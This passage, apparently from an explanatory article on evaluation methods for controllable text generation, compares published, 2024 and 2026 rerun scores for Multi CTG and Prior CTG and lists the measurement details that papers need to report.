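The same researchers had earlier rerun Multi CTG and three versions of Prior CTG with the developers' own code and trained models (Lorandi and Belz, 2024, *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*). Multi CTG scored about 85% for both sentiment and topic, close to its published results. That result makes a fault in the 2026 run more likely, although the 2026 run also used different openings.

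In the 2024 test, each system wrote five texts for each of 35 openings and each combination of requested properties. Most scores changed slightly, but all 31 pairwise rankings of the systems stayed the same. The average coefficient of variation was below 1.5, while for repeated human evaluations it is rarely below 5.

Both reruns included an extended version of Prior CTG, which also steers texts away from unwanted properties. Comparing its scores separates two kinds of stability. All these scores come from the same 35 openings:

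| Property | Original paper | 2024 rerun | 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 99.7 | 99.3 | 91.6 |
| Topic | 97.8 | 98.2 | 89.7 |

The results barely changed with the original code and scoring, but both dropped by about eight points under the shared conditions of 2026. A published lead of three or four points over a system from another paper could therefore be due entirely to differences in test conditions.

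Even in 2024, Lorandi and Belz had to write their own programs for perplexity and distinct-n because the developers had not released theirs, which meant making choices that the original papers should have settled. They also rescored the original texts with these programs, so the agreement on these measures is between two sets of texts scored the same way, not between published and new scores.

The paper and the code also listed different tools for measuring toxicity. Lorandi and Belz tried both and kept the one that came closer to the published results. The developers had probably used that tool, but choosing it this way makes the results look more reproducible. Lorandi and Belz also could not tell exactly which results some of the published averages and standard deviations covered.

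### What a paper needs to report

Many of these problems would be easy to detect if papers described their measurements fully. For each kind of score, a reader needs at least the following:

| Score | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Formula, matching rule, lemmatiser, and whether the model was told the words |
| Perplexity | Scoring model, method of averaging, text lengths, and treatment of the opening and first token |
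| Self-BLEU | N-gram length, smoothing, number of outputs, comparison within or across inputs, treatment of duplicates, and whether higher means more diverse |
| Human ratings | Exact questions and examples, scale, number of texts, raters per text, and which systems they saw together |
| LLM judge | Model version, full prompt, order of the options, and agreement with people on similar texts |

The settings for generating the text matter as much as those for scoring it. They include the inputs, random seeds, length limit, temperature and steering strength. Researchers should take these from the files used to run the experiment, since a description written afterwards may not match the code.

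Two baselines make the scores easier to interpret. Running the same model without steering shows what it achieves by chance, and would have revealed the problem with DExperts immediately. Scoring human-written sentences for the same inputs gives a realistic target for perplexity and self-BLEU. A paper that claims its outputs are usable should also report how many of them pass every test.

The most useful thing to publish is the full set of outputs, with the input for each. Anyone can then apply a different coverage formula, replace a mean perplexity with a median, or have new raters judge the same sentences. But shared outputs can't correct for differences in the task. If one system wrote about *dog, run, ball, park* and another had to fit *router, Linux, keyboard, server* into an unrelated text, comparing them requires running both on the same inputs.
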